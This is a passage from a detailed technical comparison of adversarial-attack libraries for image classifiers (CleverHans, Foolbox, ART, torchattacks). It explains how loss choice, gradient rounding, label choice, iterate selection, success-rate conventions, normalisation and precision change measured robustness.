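| CleverHans (TensorFlow) | cross-entropy | `loss_fn` argument | the model's prediction |
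| CleverHans (PyTorch) | cross-entropy | edit the code | the model's prediction |
| Foolbox 3 | cross-entropy | override one method of the attack | labels are required |
| ART | the loss in the model wrapper | choose another when wrapping the model | the model's prediction |

The AttackBench results support the Foolbox and ART rows. Cinà and colleagues report that the libraries' ℓ∞ FGSM implementations give similar results, as expected if they all follow the gradient of the same loss.

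CleverHans's own implementations differ. In the GitHub thread *Torch implemantation of the fast gradient method*, a user pointed out that the PyTorch code assumes cross-entropy, while the TensorFlow 2 code lets the user choose the loss. A maintainer agreed that the PyTorch code should offer the choice, and a contributor submitted a fix, so the installed version is worth checking. Another user asked on GitHub for the same change to the JAX code.

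In torchattacks, a separate attack called UPGD accepts cross-entropy, margin, DLR or the user's own function as its loss. Unlike PGD, it starts from the clean image by default and adds momentum, so each step carries over part of the earlier ones. Setting `decay=0` and `random_start=True` makes it match PGD. UPGD also divides each gradient by its average absolute value without guarding against zero. The margin loss is constant once the model is wrong, so its gradient is zero and the division gives NaN (not a number). Images returned with this loss are therefore worth checking for NaNs.

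ART is the most flexible library and the easiest to misuse, because the user chooses the loss. The user passes a loss to the wrapper, normally the one used for training, and FGSM and PGD both get its gradient from the wrapper. Suppose the training loss was cross-entropy with label smoothing of 0.1, a common setting. In a ten-class model, this makes the target probability for the correct class 0.91 instead of 1. If the model already gives that class 0.99, the smoothed loss rises as the model becomes more confident. An attack that maximises this loss therefore starts by pushing the image away from the decision boundary. If a paper reports "PGD from ART" without naming the loss, readers can't rule out this problem.

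### What happens when the model is very confident?

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla \text{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla z_i.$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, all the coefficients are close to 0. With two classes and a gap of $m$ between their logits, $1-p_y = 1/(1+e^m)$, which is about 0.007 for $m=5$, 0.00005 for $m=10$ and 0.000000002 for $m=20$. The gradient of the margin loss is $\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y$, where $k$ is the strongest wrong class. It doesn't shrink like this as $m$ grows.

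In exact arithmetic, a small gradient wouldn't affect an ℓ∞ attack, since the attack uses only the gradient's signs. But neural networks usually run in single precision, where the numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. Once the gap exceeds roughly 17, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and $1-p_y$ becomes 0.

In the two-pixel model from the FGSM example, the correct class led by $m = 0.48$, and a single step with ε = 0.1 fooled the model. If the correct class's logit is $m$ and the wrong class's logit is always 0, multiplying both by 100 leaves every classification unchanged, but the gap for this image grows to 48 and the wrong class's probability falls to about $10^{-21}$. The first term of the gradient then rounds to zero, and the second is zero because the wrong class's logit never changes, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. With the margin loss, the gradient is $(300, -400)$,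 its signs are $(1, -1)$, and the attack still works.

If the pixels had acted through the wrong class's logit instead, cross-entropy would have worked too, because single precision can store a number as small as $10^{-21}$. In a real network the pixels affect all the logits. Once the logit gap exceeds 17, the gradient loses the part that lowers the correct class's logit and keeps the part that raises the others, so some signs may be wrong even though the gradient isn't zero. This fits the finding in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (Yu, 2023) that rounding error in the gradient is a fundamental cause of failed attacks and depends directly on the gap between the two largest logits.

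Croce and Hein tested the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD on the cross-entropy with ε = 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every component of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits can't have made the model weaker, but this change alone made the estimate of its robustness much more accurate.

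### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation appeared to stop attacks because of this rounding. It trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. The finished network skips this division, so softmax receives logits $T$ times as large as in training. With $T = 100$, this is the same multiplication as in the two-pixel example.

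Pintor and colleagues rebuilt the defence for MNIST and attacked 100 images with 50 steps of ℓ∞ PGD, using an ε of 0.3 and a step of 0.01. Robust accuracy was 95%, but fell to 1% when they made the attack use the logits and skip the softmax. APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 99%, because its adaptive step size can't help when there is no gradient to follow. With the DLR loss, APGD reduced it to 0%.

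SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients* repeats the experiment on a distilled network. It uses only three images, but it changes only the loss. Robust accuracy falls from 100% with the default loss to 0% with a difference of logits. The tutorial also attacks the network that the distilled network learned from, and the distilled network misclassifies all the resulting images. So a transfer attack, which needs no gradient from the defended model, would also have exposed the problem.

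### What if softmax is applied twice?

The cross-entropy functions in these attacks expect logits and apply softmax to them. If the model already ends in a softmax layer, the loss function applies softmax again to the resulting probabilities. The code still runs because logits and probabilities are both lists of numbers.

HaimFisher came close to this mistake in *The compute_gradient function has an unnecessary requirement*. The post describes a CleverHans attack on InceptionV3, an image classifier that ends in softmax by default, and the code stores the model's final output as `logits_model`. HaimFisher had chosen a loss that expects probabilities, and CleverHans stopped with an error because that loss has no `logits` argument. CleverHans's default loss would have run without an error and applied softmax a second time.

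The consequences depend on the attack. For an untargeted attack on a ten-class model that is almost certain of the correct class, the derivatives imply that the gradient keeps nearly the same direction and about 85% of its length. This would barely change an ℓ∞ attack, but it would not reduce the rounding problem either.

For a targeted attack, the mistake is much worse. With logits, the cross-entropy for the target class pushes that class's logit up with a strength of $1-p_t$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. This strength is close to 1 at the start, when $p_t$ is very small. With a second softmax, it is about $1.15\,p_t$. If $p_t$ starts at one in a million, the push is almost a million times weaker than it should be.

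Passing probabilities also makes the other two losses ineffective. A margin between probabilities can't go below −1, and it is almost flat near that value, where an attack on a confident model starts. DLR computed from probabilities also starts near −1 and barely changes.

The loss on clean images shows whether softmax has been applied twice. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a cross-entropy with two softmaxes can't fall below $\log(1 + (K-1)/e)$ for $K$ classes. This minimum is 1.46 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 5.91 for ImageNet's thousand, while a confident and correct model should have a loss near 0.

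### How much does the loss matter on ordinary models?

Distillation is an extreme case. For a more typical figure, Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness and averaged the robust accuracy. For PGD they tried three step sizes, with and without momentum, and the table has the version that most often did best:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
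| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy lowered average robust accuracy by four to five and a half points, while changing the algorithm from PGD to APGD lowered it by one to two. Four libraries that all use cross-entropy can therefore agree on a robust accuracy that is several points too high. Under the ℓ2 norm, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference.

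The margin loss and DLR are about equally good on average, but DLR has fewer bad failures. The margin loss was 21 points worse than DLR on one model and never more than 5 points better.

DLR can still be the weaker choice. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with both losses on the two defences that had looked strong against PGD with raw gradients. On the detector-based defence, robust accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR, because the DLR attack couldn't avoid rejection. On deep neural rejection, the figures were 2% and 20%. That model gives almost equal scores to all classes when an image is unlike its training data, so the denominator of DLR becomes tiny and the loss saturates. DLR is also exactly −1 if the second- and third-highest scores tie, however far ahead the correct class is, so lowering the correct class's score gains nothing.

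On six other published defences, with 100 images each, the two losses gave much closer results. DLR gave the lower robust accuracy on three, by 3 to 5 points, and cross-entropy on two, by 1 or 2 points. They tied on the sixth. Since neither loss is always stronger, running both and keeping the best result for each image is safer than choosing one.

### Does the loss explain the APGD gap on ImageNet?

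In AttackBench, the original APGD code had an average ℓ∞ optimality of 39.1% on the ImageNet models, compared with 97% for AdvLib's version. Under ℓ2, the scores were 36.2% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses DLR by default. They report no run in which only the loss changed, so they haven't shown that the difference in loss caused the gap.

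Given their other results, the loss is probably not the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, the two versions have the same difference in loss, but both score roughly 97.5% under ℓ∞. On the ImageNet models, Foolbox's BIM scores 98% with plain cross-entropy, so cross-entropy attacks can succeed on those models. Perhaps the loss interacts with something particular to APGD, or the original code had some other problem with the larger images. Running AdvLib's APGD with cross-entropy would show how much the loss contributes.

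### Which label does the attack use?

An untargeted attack raises the loss for either the true label or the label the model predicts for the clean image. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a class the user picks.

The true label and the prediction differ only for images that the model already misclassifies. If the attack uses the true label, it pushes such an image further from the correct class, and the image normally stays misclassified. If it uses the predicted label, it pushes the image away from the wrong class, possibly into the correct one. Suppose the two-pixel model misclassifies an image with $m = -0.2$. One FGSM step with ε = 0.1 changes $m$ by 0.7 (ignoring clipping), so $m$ becomes −0.9 with the true label and +0.5 with the predicted label, and in the second case the model now classifies the image correctly.

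Using the model's predictions as labels raises the measured robust accuracy over a whole test set. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack using the true labels fools it on 500 of those, so robust accuracy is 40%. If the attack uses predictions instead and accidentally corrects 30 of the 100 images the model got wrong, robust accuracy is 43%. The gap can't exceed the model's ordinary error rate, so it matters most for inaccurate models.

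The practice of using the model's predictions as labels comes from adversarial training. FGSM with the true label can leave a pattern in the image that reveals the label, and a model trained on such images may learn to use that pattern. This is called label leaking, and a comment in *attack utils* on GitHub gives it as the reason for using the model's output during training. That reason doesn't apply when evaluating a trained model, so the true labels are the better choice there.

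CleverHans's TensorFlow PGD predicts the label once, on the clean image, and uses it for every step. A PGD loop that calls FGSM repeatedly without labels behaves differently. In IRT SystemX's copy of the PyTorch function, each call predicts the label again. Once the attack succeeds, the next step treats the wrong prediction as the label and pushes the image away from it, perhaps back towards the original class.

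Setting `targeted=True` in the same function can cause a worse error, because it reverses the sign of the loss. If the user also passes the true labels, the attack pushes the model towards the correct answer, and if the user passes no labels, it strengthens the current prediction. In both cases the attack will seem to fail on nearly every image that the model had right. The TensorFlow version has separate arguments for the two kinds of label and stops with an error if it receives both.

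### How does PGD turn the gradient into a step?

ℓ∞ PGD takes the sign of the gradient, and ℓ2 PGD divides the gradient by its length. Both operations discard the gradient's size, so a step has the same length whether the loss is steep or almost flat.

In the GitHub issue *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation*, a user claimed that CleverHans doesn't divide the gradient by its norm. Commenters disagreed about whether PGD should do this. One correctly argued that a different step size for each image would have the same effect, but users normally set a single step size for the whole test set. The claim was probably mistaken. In the CleverHans source code, each PGD step calls the fast gradient method with the step size in place of ε, and that method scales the gradient to the given length. To confirm this, one can run a single ℓ2 step from the clean image and measure the distance moved,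 which should equal the step size unless clipping shortened it.

CleverHans's TensorFlow version also has an option, `clip_grad`, which is off by default. It ignores pixels already at the limit of the valid range if the step would push them past it. This leaves more of an ℓ2 step for the pixels that can move, but it changes nothing under ℓ∞, where each pixel's step is separate.

As in ℓ2 FGSM, the guard against division by zero can shorten the step when the gradient is tiny. The ℓ2 PGD in Torchattacks adds $10^{-10}$ to the gradient's length. If an image's own gradient has a length of $2 \times 10^{-9}$, the step is 95% of its intended length when the image is attacked alone, but only 14% in a batch of 128. The batch size can therefore change the result of the attack for very confident models.

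With a raw gradient, the problem affects far more images. Pintor and colleagues attacked the detector-based defence using 50 steps, a step size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.031. They left out the sign because the defence's inventors had done so. If a pixel's gradient is 0.001, a raw step moves the pixel by 0.00001, and all 50 steps together move it by less than 2% of ε. With the sign, the pixel reaches the ε limit on the fourth step.

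The repair that lowered robust accuracy from 77% to 1% both restored the sign and doubled the number of steps. Restoring the sign probably mattered more, because with it the original 50 steps would have been enough to cross the budget many times over.

The drop from 75% to 3% for deep neural rejection is weaker evidence about the sign. That evaluation also used raw gradients, but the repair changed the attack's objective and number of steps. The original step size was 0.3, nearly ten times the budget of 0.031. That may be reasonable when it multiplies a very small gradient, but with the sign it would move every pixel to the edge of its range at each step. Adding the sign to such an attack therefore also requires a new step size.

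## Which example does the library return, and how are successes counted?

Pintor and colleagues found that PGD returned the last iterate in all four libraries, even if an earlier iterate had fooled the model and the last one did not. This seems to hide few or no successes on ordinary models, but on two defences with erratic gradients it hid successes on about a quarter of the images for one and about a third for the other. The success rate also depends on which inputs the researcher counts, so the same altered images can give a rate of 45%, 50% or 55%.

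### How PGD loses a success

The one-pixel model from the discussion of step sizes is enough to show the problem. There, $u$ is the pixel's change as a fraction of ε, and the model is wrong only for $u$ between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose PGD starts from the clean image and takes steps of 0.25ε, the torchattacks default at a budget of 8/255:

| Step | $u$ | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right |
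| 1 | 0.25 | right |
| 2 | 0.50 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.25 | right |
| 4 | 0.50 | wrong |

The loss is highest at 0.45, so when the pixel reaches 0.50, the next step moves it back to 0.25, and it alternates between the two values from then on. With ten steps, the attack returns 0.50 and succeeds. With 11 steps, it returns 0.25 and fails, although five of the earlier iterates fooled the model. Foolbox's default step of ε/30 avoids the problem here because the pixel ends up alternating between 0.43 and 0.47, and the model is wrong at both values.

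The problem can occur even if the loss rises at every step, because a correctly classified image can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one, as in the earlier example of two restarts.

### How often does it happen?

Pintor and colleagues call such a case a silent success. They counted them on 100 inputs per model:

| Model | Robust accuracy with the last iterate | Silent successes |
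|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 23% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 33% |
| MalConv (detects Windows malware) | 26% | 12% |
| Adversarially trained network | 48% | none |
| Ordinary Wide-ResNet | 0% | none |

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss jump between almost identical images. A tiny random change to an image altered its loss by 41% on average, compared with 0.06% for the adversarially trained network. Successive iterates can therefore easily cross into a wrong class and back.

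If both figures for this defence come from the same run, 23 of the 67 images that appeared to survive had fooled the model at an earlier step of the attack. Returning the best iterate would have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 44% without changing the attack's path. The repaired evaluation lowered it to 9%, but it also averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points near each image and took more steps.

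For random input transformations, there were 33 silent successes even though only 32 images survived. This is probably because the defence transforms each image at random before classifying it, so the model can give different answers for the same image. One check of the last iterate may have found it correctly classified while another found it misclassified.

The two soundly evaluated models are weaker evidence than they appear. On the Wide-ResNet, the last iterate fooled the model every time, so no silent success was possible. On the adversarially trained network, 48 images survived, and no earlier iterate of any of them had fooled the model. With so few images, the true share of silent successes among survivors could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence), or about three points of robust accuracy. The original evaluations of the other five defences had no silent successes, so the problem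 seems mostly confined to models with noisy losses.

SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* compares two versions of PGD on another k-winners-take-all model, with the same ε, step size, number of steps and starting point. Foolbox's version leaves robust accuracy at 100%. SecML-Torch's version, which keeps the best iterate, lowers it to 60%. The test has only five images, so the two results differ by two images. Averaging the gradient over nearby points lowers robust accuracy further, to 20%.

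### Do the current versions still return the last iterate?

In its current source code, Torchattacks returns the images from the final PGD step, because each step overwrites the images from the previous one. The code computes the model's output before each update, so it never runs the model on the images it returns.

Pintor and colleagues examined CleverHans 4.0.0, which is still the latest release, and found the fault in its PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX code. The older TensorFlow code in CleverHans also runs for a fixed number of steps and replaces the example at each one.

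Foolbox has had one release since 3.3.3, the version examined. It still lists only the step size, the number of steps and the random start as settings for PGD, so users can't make it return the best iterate.

ART is the least certain case. Pintor and colleagues examined version 1.11.0, and the library has since reached 1.20.1. Its PGD may now combine several restarts per input, but that wouldn't help if each restart still returns its own last iterate.

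Users can test whether an installed version keeps the best iterate without reading its code. They can run PGD from the clean image with one step, then two, then three. If the library returns the last iterate, a run of $n$ steps returns iterate $n$, so these runs reproduce the sequence. If an image fools the model after two steps but not after three, the library doesn't keep the best iterate. The one-pixel model is a good test case because the attack's success alternates from step to step. An ordinary robust model might never show the difference.

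All four libraries share the fault of returning the last iterate, but this doesn't by itself make them disagree, since runs with identical iterates return the same example. On a model like k-winners-take-all, though, the result for many images depends on where the run stops, so one extra step or a different random start can change which images count as fooled.

### Keeping the best iterate

The remedy from Pintor and colleagues is to wrap the attack in a function that keeps track of the best example found so far and returns it at the end. AttackBench does something similar for its own scores. For PGD with a fixed ε, the procedure is short:

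1. At each iterate, check the model's answer, which PGD has already computed on the way to the gradient.
2. If the answer is wrong, save the iterate, unless an earlier one fooled the model with a higher loss.
3. After the last step, run the model once more to check the final iterate.
4. If no iterate fooled the model, return the last one.

The extra cost is one forward pass. A ten-step attack needs 21 passes instead of 20.

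The fourth rule matters when a researcher makes adversarial examples on one model and tests them on another. AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example, and Pintor and colleagues point out that this makes such transfer tests flawed. The researcher can't test the perturbed image on the second model, which it might have fooled even though it failed on the first.

Returning the last iterate is arguably not a fault in the libraries. The PGD formula defines a sequence of steps, and the natural result is the image after the last step. Anyone reproducing a published PGD result, or comparing two libraries iterate by iterate, needs that image. ARES, another attack library, makes keeping the best iterate an option in its PGD, which suggests that its developers see it as an addition to the algorithm.

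The reply is a fair description of the algorithm, but it doesn't justify using the last iterate to measure robustness. Every iterate is within the perturbation budget, and a white-box attacker can check each one and keep any that works. If one of them fools the model, the image is vulnerable, even if later iterates fail. A library could return the last iterate by default and the best one on request.

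When a model's predictions are randomized, keeping the best iterate can overstate the attack's success, because an iterate may be kept after fooling the model once by chance. Suppose every iterate of some image has a 5% chance of fooling the model on each run. Over ten iterates, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, but the saved example would still fool the model only 5% of the time. The researcher should run such a model on the saved example several more times before counting it as a success.

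### Which inputs should the success rate count?

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack, and the attack fools it on 450 of those. If the other 100 images remain misclassified, robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate (ASR) can be any of three numbers. In the last column, $a$ is the ordinary accuracy and $r$ is the robust accuracy.

| What counts as a success | Out of | ASR | Formula |
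|---|---|---|---|
| right before the attack, wrong after | the 900 images the model got right | 50% | $1 - r/a$ |
| right before the attack, wrong after | all 1,000 images | 45% | $a - r$ |
| wrong after the attack | all 1,000 images | 55% | $1 - r$ |

The choice of convention can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has an ordinary accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 45%, and model B has 80% and 40%. The attack's success rate is 53% on A and 50% on B by the first convention, and 50% on A and 40% on B by the second, so B looks more robust by both. By the third, the rates are 55% on A and 60% on B, so A looks more robust. Another drawback of the second convention is that an attack on B can score at most 80%, even if it succeeds on every image that B originally classified correctly.

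Robust accuracy has fewer variants, but simply counting the images classified correctly after the attack overstates it if the attack accidentally corrects some of the model's original errors. This can happen when the attack uses the model's predictions as labels or when the loss is very noisy. Counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack avoids the problem.

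### Success flags and helper functions

Example calls from Kim show that Foolbox returns a success flag for each image along with the images, while ART and torchattacks return only images. CleverHans's PyTorch function also returns only images, judging by the copy that IRT SystemX keeps. With ART, torchattacks and CleverHans, the user has to run the model on the returned images and count the successes.

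A flag saves that work, but if it is true whenever the model misclassifies the returned image, it is also true for images the model got wrong from the start. Averaging the flags in the example then gives 55%. Running the attack with a negligible ε shows which definition the library uses. The share of true flags should be 10% if the original errors count as successes, and about 0% if they don't.

ART counts successes with a separate function, `compute_success`. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.utils* describes the result as the percentage of successful adversarial samples but doesn't explain how the function treats images that the model already misclassified. The function receives both the clean images and the labels, so it may compare the model's predictions before and after the attack instead of comparing the later prediction with the true label. In that case, an original error also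 counts as a success if the attack moves it to any other class, and the example would give between 45% and 55%. Passing the clean images in place of the adversarial ones as well would test how the function treats original errors. A result of 10% would mean that they all count as successes.

Another ART function, `compute_accuracy`, leaves out images on which the model abstains by default. This affects defences that can reject suspicious inputs. If such a model rejects 300 of 1,000 attacked images, classifies 420 correctly and gets 280 wrong, the default accuracy is 420 out of 700, or 60%. Counting rejections as errors gives 42%. The function also returns the share of images that the model answered, here 70%, and the 60% is misleading without it.

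SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification* defines the success rate of an untargeted attack as 1 minus the accuracy on all the altered images, which gives 55% in the example. When an attack is run several times, a related function counts it as successful on an image if any run fooled the model.

Counting successes requires running the model on the returned images, not just counting the images that changed. In torchattacks, PGD perturbs every image it receives, including those the model already gets wrong, while FAB, which looks for the smallest adversarial change, works only on correctly classified images.

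### Rounding at the edge of the budget

FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD often move pixels by exactly ε, so rounding errors can put an example over the budget. In single precision, adding 8/255 to a pixel value between 0.5 and 1 can give a result up to $3 \times 10^{-8}$ too large. With 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, at least one will usually exceed the budget slightly. A program that accepts only examples with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ could therefore reject nearly every FGSM image and report a success rate near zero. A tolerance of about $10^{-6}$ prevents this and is far too small to help the attacker.

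Saving the images with 8-bit pixel values causes larger errors. Many CIFAR-10 evaluations use an ε of 0.031, which is 7.905 brightness levels. Rounding a full-size change to the nearest level makes it 8 levels, or about 0.0314, which exceeds ε. Some code drops the fraction instead of rounding. A pixel at level 100 that should rise to 107.905 then ends at 107, a change of seven levels, while one that should fall to 92.095 ends at 92, a change of eight.

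ART's `clip_and_round` function rounds images to a chosen grid, such as multiples of 1/255. After rounding with any tool, the researcher should measure the change and run the model again, because a success flag applies only to the image that the attack returned.

### Stopping at the first success

An attack can also keep a successful example by stopping as soon as it finds one. In Foolbox 2, PGD had a `return_early` option for this. Foolbox 3 has no such option for PGD, but its Carlini–Wagner attack still has one, which is on by default.

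For a deterministic model, stopping early gives the same success rate as keeping the best iterate, provided the two attacks follow the same path and check the same iterates. It also saves time on images that are misclassified after only a few steps. But code that attacks images in batches has to stop separately for each image. If it continues until the whole batch is misclassified at once, it keeps changing images that are already misclassified, and the model may classify some of them correctly again.

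The examples themselves will usually differ. The first iterate to fool the model tends to be only just past the decision boundary, so it may no longer fool the model after rounding to 8 bits. It is also less likely to fool a second model. If the examples will be saved or tried on another model, it is better to continue the attack and keep the successful iterate with the highest loss.

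## Can the code around the model cause the difference?

The code around the model can cause the difference. An attack treats the model as a function from images to logits and applies ε to that function's inputs. If one library receives pixel values and another receives normalised values, an ε of 8/255 lets the second attack change each pixel only about a quarter as much as the first, and this may not raise an error in either library. Clipping, training mode, low-precision arithmetic and 8-bit files can also change a result without warning.

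### How each library reaches the model

Torchattacks takes the PyTorch model itself. CleverHans's PyTorch attacks take any function that returns logits, while its older TensorFlow attacks need the model in one of CleverHans's own classes. Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) wrap the model in an object that can also hold the pixel limits and the normalisation.

| | torchattacks | CleverHans | Foolbox 3 | ART |
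|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limits | always 0 to 1 | user's choice, none by default | `bounds` in the wrapper | `clip_values` in the wrapper, optional |
| Normalisation | a layer in the model, or a setting | user's job | `preprocessing` in the wrapper | `preprocessing` in the wrapper |
| Evaluation mode | switches to it by default | user's job | warns if the model is in training mode | switches to it by default |

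The last row is the most likely to vary between versions. Printing `model.training` inside a PyTorch model's forward function shows which mode an attack uses.

A wrapper also makes it possible to attack one function and score another. Suppose the wrapper normalises each image, but the researcher later tests the altered images on the network without the wrapper. The network then receives values on a different scale from its training data, and its mistakes count as successes for the attack.

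### What does ε = 8/255 mean after normalisation?

Most image classifiers expect normalised inputs. For each colour channel, the code subtracts the mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, both measured on the training images:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A change of $\delta'$ in the normalised value is therefore a change of $\sigma\delta'$ in the pixel. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and an ε of 8/255 applied to $x'$, the pixel can change by only

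$$0.25 \times \frac{8}{255} = \frac{2}{255}.$$

The attack gets a quarter of the budget that the paper reports, so the model looks more robust than it is. To allow a pixel change of 8/255, the user would have to enter 32/255.

σ differs between channels, so no single number is exactly right for all three. For CIFAR-10 the usual values are about 0.247, 0.243 and 0.262, so an ε of 8/255 allows changes of 1.98, 1.94 and 2.10 brightness levels in red, green and blue.

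Under ℓ∞, a separate ε for each channel solves this completely. Normalisation multiplies each component of the gradient by a positive σ, which doesn't change its sign, so the attack moves every pixel in the same direction as before. Under ℓ2, the direction changes too, since the channel with the largest σ gets more of the step. Putting the normalisation inside the function under attack is simpler, and the attack then works on pixel values throughout.

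According to the Torchattacks project description, users should scale images to between 0 and 1 and add a normalisation layer to the model, because the attack doesn't undo normalisation. Later versions added a setting, `set_normalization_used`, for users who want to pass normalised images. It gives the attack the mean and standard deviation, so the attack can convert the images back to pixel values first.

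talrub (2024) asked on GitHub why this setting was necessary for MNIST, whose pixels already lie between 0 and 1. It is necessary because normalisation moves some of them outside that range. With the usual MNIST values ($\mu = 0.1307$, $\sigma = 0.3081$), black becomes −0.42 and white becomes 2.82. An attack that clips to the range from 0 to 1 turns these into 0 and 1, which correspond to pixel values of 0.13 and 0.44. Clipping therefore removes more than two thirds of the digit's contrast, even with a perturbation budget of zero.

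Recent versions of torchattacks seem to stop with an error if the images fall outside 0 to 1. This catches normalised MNIST digits, but not every wrong scale. Images divided by 255 twice, for example, are almost black but still within the limits.

### Images from 0 to 255

An attack can look far too weak or far too strong if ε is on the wrong pixel scale. It almost never succeeds with an ε of 8/255 on pixels that range from 0 to 255, while an ε of 8 on pixels that range from 0 to 1 lets it replace the image with any other.

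The TensorFlow version of PGD in CleverHans catches some of these mistakes. If the user supplies pixel limits, it checks that the images lie within them and, under ℓ∞, that ε isn't larger than the range. For example, an ε of 8 with limits of 0 and 1 raises an error. But if the images and limits both run from 0 to 255, and ε and the step size are both 255 times too small, every check passes.

### Does CleverHans clip if the user gives no limits?

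No. Like the PyTorch version, the TensorFlow version clips only to limits that the user supplies. Both limits default to `None`, and with those defaults the code doesn't check the range of the images either.

The two-pixel model from the FGSM example shows how an attack can succeed only because its output isn't clipped. The image is $(0.95,\ 0.50)$, and the model is right when $m = 1.33 - 3x_1 + 4x_2$ is positive. With ε = 0.08, FGSM moves the image to $(1.03,\ 0.42)$, where $m = -0.08$ and the model is wrong. But the first pixel is now brighter than white, which an image file can't store. With clipping, that pixel stops at 1, $m$ is 0.01, and the model is still right.

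Most of the faults in this comparison make attacks look weaker than they are, but failing to clip pixel values to the valid range makes them look stronger. The effect should be largest for MNIST, where most pixels are completely black, with a value of 0. Without clipping, an attack with an ε of 0.3 can lower any of these pixels to −0.3, whereas with clipping it can only raise them.

Wrong limits do more damage than missing ones. If the user passes normalised images with limits of 0 and 1, clipping alone changes the images, as with the MNIST digits. The TensorFlow version of CleverHans would stop in this case because the inputs violate the limits, unless the user switches off its `sanity_checks` option.

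### Training mode

Some layers behave differently in training and evaluation modes. In PyTorch, `model.train()` and `model.eval()` switch between the two. The forum thread *What does "model.training" in the transfer learning tutorial mean?* gives the example of dropout, which sets a random selection of a layer's values to zero during training and does nothing in evaluation mode.

If the model stays in training mode during the attack, each gradient comes from a different random version of the network, so PGD follows a noisier path than it would in evaluation mode. If the researcher then switches to evaluation mode before scoring, the attack will probably look weaker than it is. If the researcher also scores in training mode, the model makes more mistakes of its own, which inflate the attack's measured success rate.

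Batch normalisation causes a less obvious problem when the model is in training mode. The layer rescales its inputs using a mean and a variance. In evaluation mode these are stored values, but in training mode the layer computes them from the current batch, so the model's prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The same image can fool the model in one batch but not in another.

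In training mode, each forward pass also updates the stored values. By default, PyTorch keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new one. After the 40 steps of Foolbox's default PGD, only $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%, of the original value is left. A second library tested afterwards would therefore attack a model that the first one had changed.

Torchattacks has options to keep the whole model, or only its dropout or batch normalisation layers, in training mode during an attack. These options are useful for some kinds of adversarial training, but they should be off when measuring robustness.

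### Numerical precision

Single precision is precise enough for any change an attack normally makes, but lower precision can be too coarse for small steps. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0039 apart, roughly one brightness level.

Suppose someone converts both the model and the images to bfloat16 and runs Foolbox's default PGD with an ε of 8/255. Each step is ε/30, or about 0.001. bfloat16 values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so when the step is added to a pixel in that range, the result rounds back to the pixel's starting value. The default step in torchattacks is 2/255, or about 0.008, which is large enough to change these pixels. The two libraries would give different results because of rounding, which neither library lists in its settings.

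Even in single precision, a graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding differences can flip the gradient signs that FGSM uses. The Torchattacks description recommends a deterministic setting in cuDNN, Nvidia's neural-network library, for users who want the same random seed to produce the same images. Anyone who compares two libraries pixel by pixel needs this setting too.

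### Saving the images before scoring them

Rounding to 8 bits erases any change smaller than half a brightness level, so its effect on an attack depends on the norm and the image size. It leaves an ℓ∞ attack that changes pixels by 8/255 almost intact.

An ℓ2 attack may not. Consider an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over all the values:

| Image size | Number of values | Change per value | After rounding |
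|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 2.3 levels | 2 levels |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.33 levels | nothing |

On the larger image, rounding restores the original exactly. Real attacks spread the change unevenly, so some of it would remain after rounding, but the success rate could still fall a lot. A lossy format such as JPEG alters the pixels further.

The scale can also go wrong when the researcher loads the files. According to the torchattacks description, its 8-bit output must be divided by 255 before it goes back into the model. If the researcher forgets, the model receives values up to 255 instead of values up to 1. Its accuracy will probably collapse, and the attack will seem to have succeeded on almost every image.

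### Reports of attacks that change the image at ε = 0

The formulas for FGSM and PGD return the clean image when the budget is zero, as long as the image is within the valid range. If accuracy still falls, something around the attack has changed the image or the model. Users have reported such a drop with at least two of the libraries.

In *how does convert pytorch model to tf work*, a question about CleverHans, axewang described a PyTorch model with 99.05% test accuracy. After conversion to TensorFlow, it scored 97.94% under FGSM with ε = 0. The 1.11-point drop could come from the conversion or from dropout that was still active. The only answer recommended CleverHans's newer PyTorch version, which needs no conversion, but didn't establish whether the conversion had caused the drop.

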